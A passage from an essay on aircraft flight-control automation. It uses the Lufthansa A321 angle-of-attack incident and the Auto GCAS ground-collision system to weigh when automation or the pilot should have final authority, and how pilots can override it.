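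The nose dropped further than the co-pilot intended. He pulled the sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over and pulled fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than before, but the captain had to keep the sidestick more than halfway back to hold that altitude.

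While the protection is active, the sidestick sets a target angle of attack. Releasing the stick selects the lower threshold, and pulling it fully back selects the highest permitted angle, which was 5.8° when the upset began. The computers lower the nose whenever the measured angle is above the target. With the reading stuck at 4.5°, lowering the nose could not bring it down to the target, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the target close to 4.5°.

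Both thresholds fall as speed increases. If the highest permitted angle drops below the frozen reading, even a full pull sets too low a target angle. Airbus later warned pilots that pulling fully back might not stop the nose from dropping.

Having three vanes made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers rejected the third vane because its readings differed from those of the other two, though it was the only one still moving. The aircraft's fault display also pointed to the third vane. The crew texted maintenance technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off the unit that processed that vane's data. The crew did so, but nothing changed.

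The technicians then looked at the readings and realised that the other two vanes might be frozen. At their suggestion, the crew switched off the unit for the second vane, about 55 minutes after the upset began. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the captain no longer had to pull. The autopilot worked again, and the crew continued to their destination.

A month later Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three data units if such a failure occurred, and the European regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015) then ordered airlines to replace sensors on this family of aircraft.

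A soft limit would have helped the Lufthansa crew more than the Qantas crew. The Lufthansa crew had plenty of time to pull harder, and doing so would probably have stopped the descent much sooner. But they would still have had to fight the controls until somebody found the right switch.

### A system that acts only at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground for a few seconds. It compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map and warns the pilot of an impending collision. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up, then returns control once the jet is safe. Defence Blog notes that the system activates without pilot input, but the pilot can override it.

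Its designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. **Do no harm:** The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger itself.
2. **Do not impede:** The system must not interfere with what the pilot is trying to do. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs most of its fighter units, says it should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision.
3. **Prevent collisions:** The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

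Preventing collisions ranks last among the priorities of a system built to prevent them because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them, as office workers did with their automated blinds. The ranking leads designers to make the system wait as long as it safely can before intervening.

Suppose a jet is diving at 30° and 400 knots, losing about 340 feet of height each second. A 5 g pull-up uses about 470 feet, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and for the aircraft to respond, so the system could wait until about 1.4 seconds before impact. A real system has to start a little earlier, to leave a margin, but by then a conscious pilot who intends to pull up will usually have done so, and there is almost no time left to find out why a pilot hasn't.

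Pilots sometimes cannot respond at all, because hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them pass out. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, and Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who also passed out. The system pulled all three aircraft up. An unconscious pilot cannot supply missing information or catch a design error, so these reasons for giving the pilot final authority do not apply during those few seconds.

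The highest published count for the F-16, on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also lists 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. The F-22 has one seat, so the combined total is 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s saved since September 2014, which is probably an older count.

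The potential benefit is larger. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The number of lives saved is good evidence that the system meets the third requirement, but measuring how well it meets the first two would also require a count of unwanted activations.

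### What each side's argument needs

Automation can have the last word only if its measurements are trustworthy, which takes more than extra copies of the same sensor. Using the middle of three readings would have filtered out the Qantas spikes, since two of the three sources were correct. It would not have helped on the Lufthansa flight, where the same cold froze two vanes. A better check would compare the vanes' readings with an estimate from other instruments, such as the synthetic angle of attack now on the 737 MAX 10.

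Designers should also limit what the automation can do, so that a mistake does little damage. Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up for a few seconds, which is usually safe even if there is no hill ahead. A nose-down command is riskier near the ground, so below 500 feet the A330's protection acted only after the measured angle of attack had stayed too high for at least two seconds. Airbus found in simulations that the Qantas spikes would not have caused a pitch-down below that height. The redesigned MCAS has a limit on its total movement. The A321's protection had no time limit, and it held the nose-down demand for most of an hour.

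The argument for giving the person the last word depends on the person having time to judge. The Lufthansa crew had an hour, people on the ground to consult, and instruments that let them check their speed. They were right to remove the automation's control and should have been able to do it sooner. A pilot who is 1.4 seconds from the ground cannot make that kind of judgment. The Qantas captain correctly thought his aircraft was not stalling, but the first pitch-down command was over in less than two seconds.

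A person who has time to act also needs a working way to override the automation. Airbus designed its protections to survive any single system failure. That protects against a stall when one component breaks, but it also kept the A321's crew from removing a faulty protection by switching off only the first unit they tried. They needed a procedure that was not in their handbook.

The simplest override is to let pilots pull harder, but pulling back can be either right or badly wrong. The captain of Flight 3407 pulled back during a real stall, and the Qantas and Lufthansa captains pulled back against a false one. A force sensor would measure much the same thing in each case. For stall protection, a separate, clearly labelled switch is probably better than a soft limit that pilots can override by force. A startled pilot is less likely to press the switch by reflex, and a crew that has worked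 out that the sensors are wrong can use it at once.
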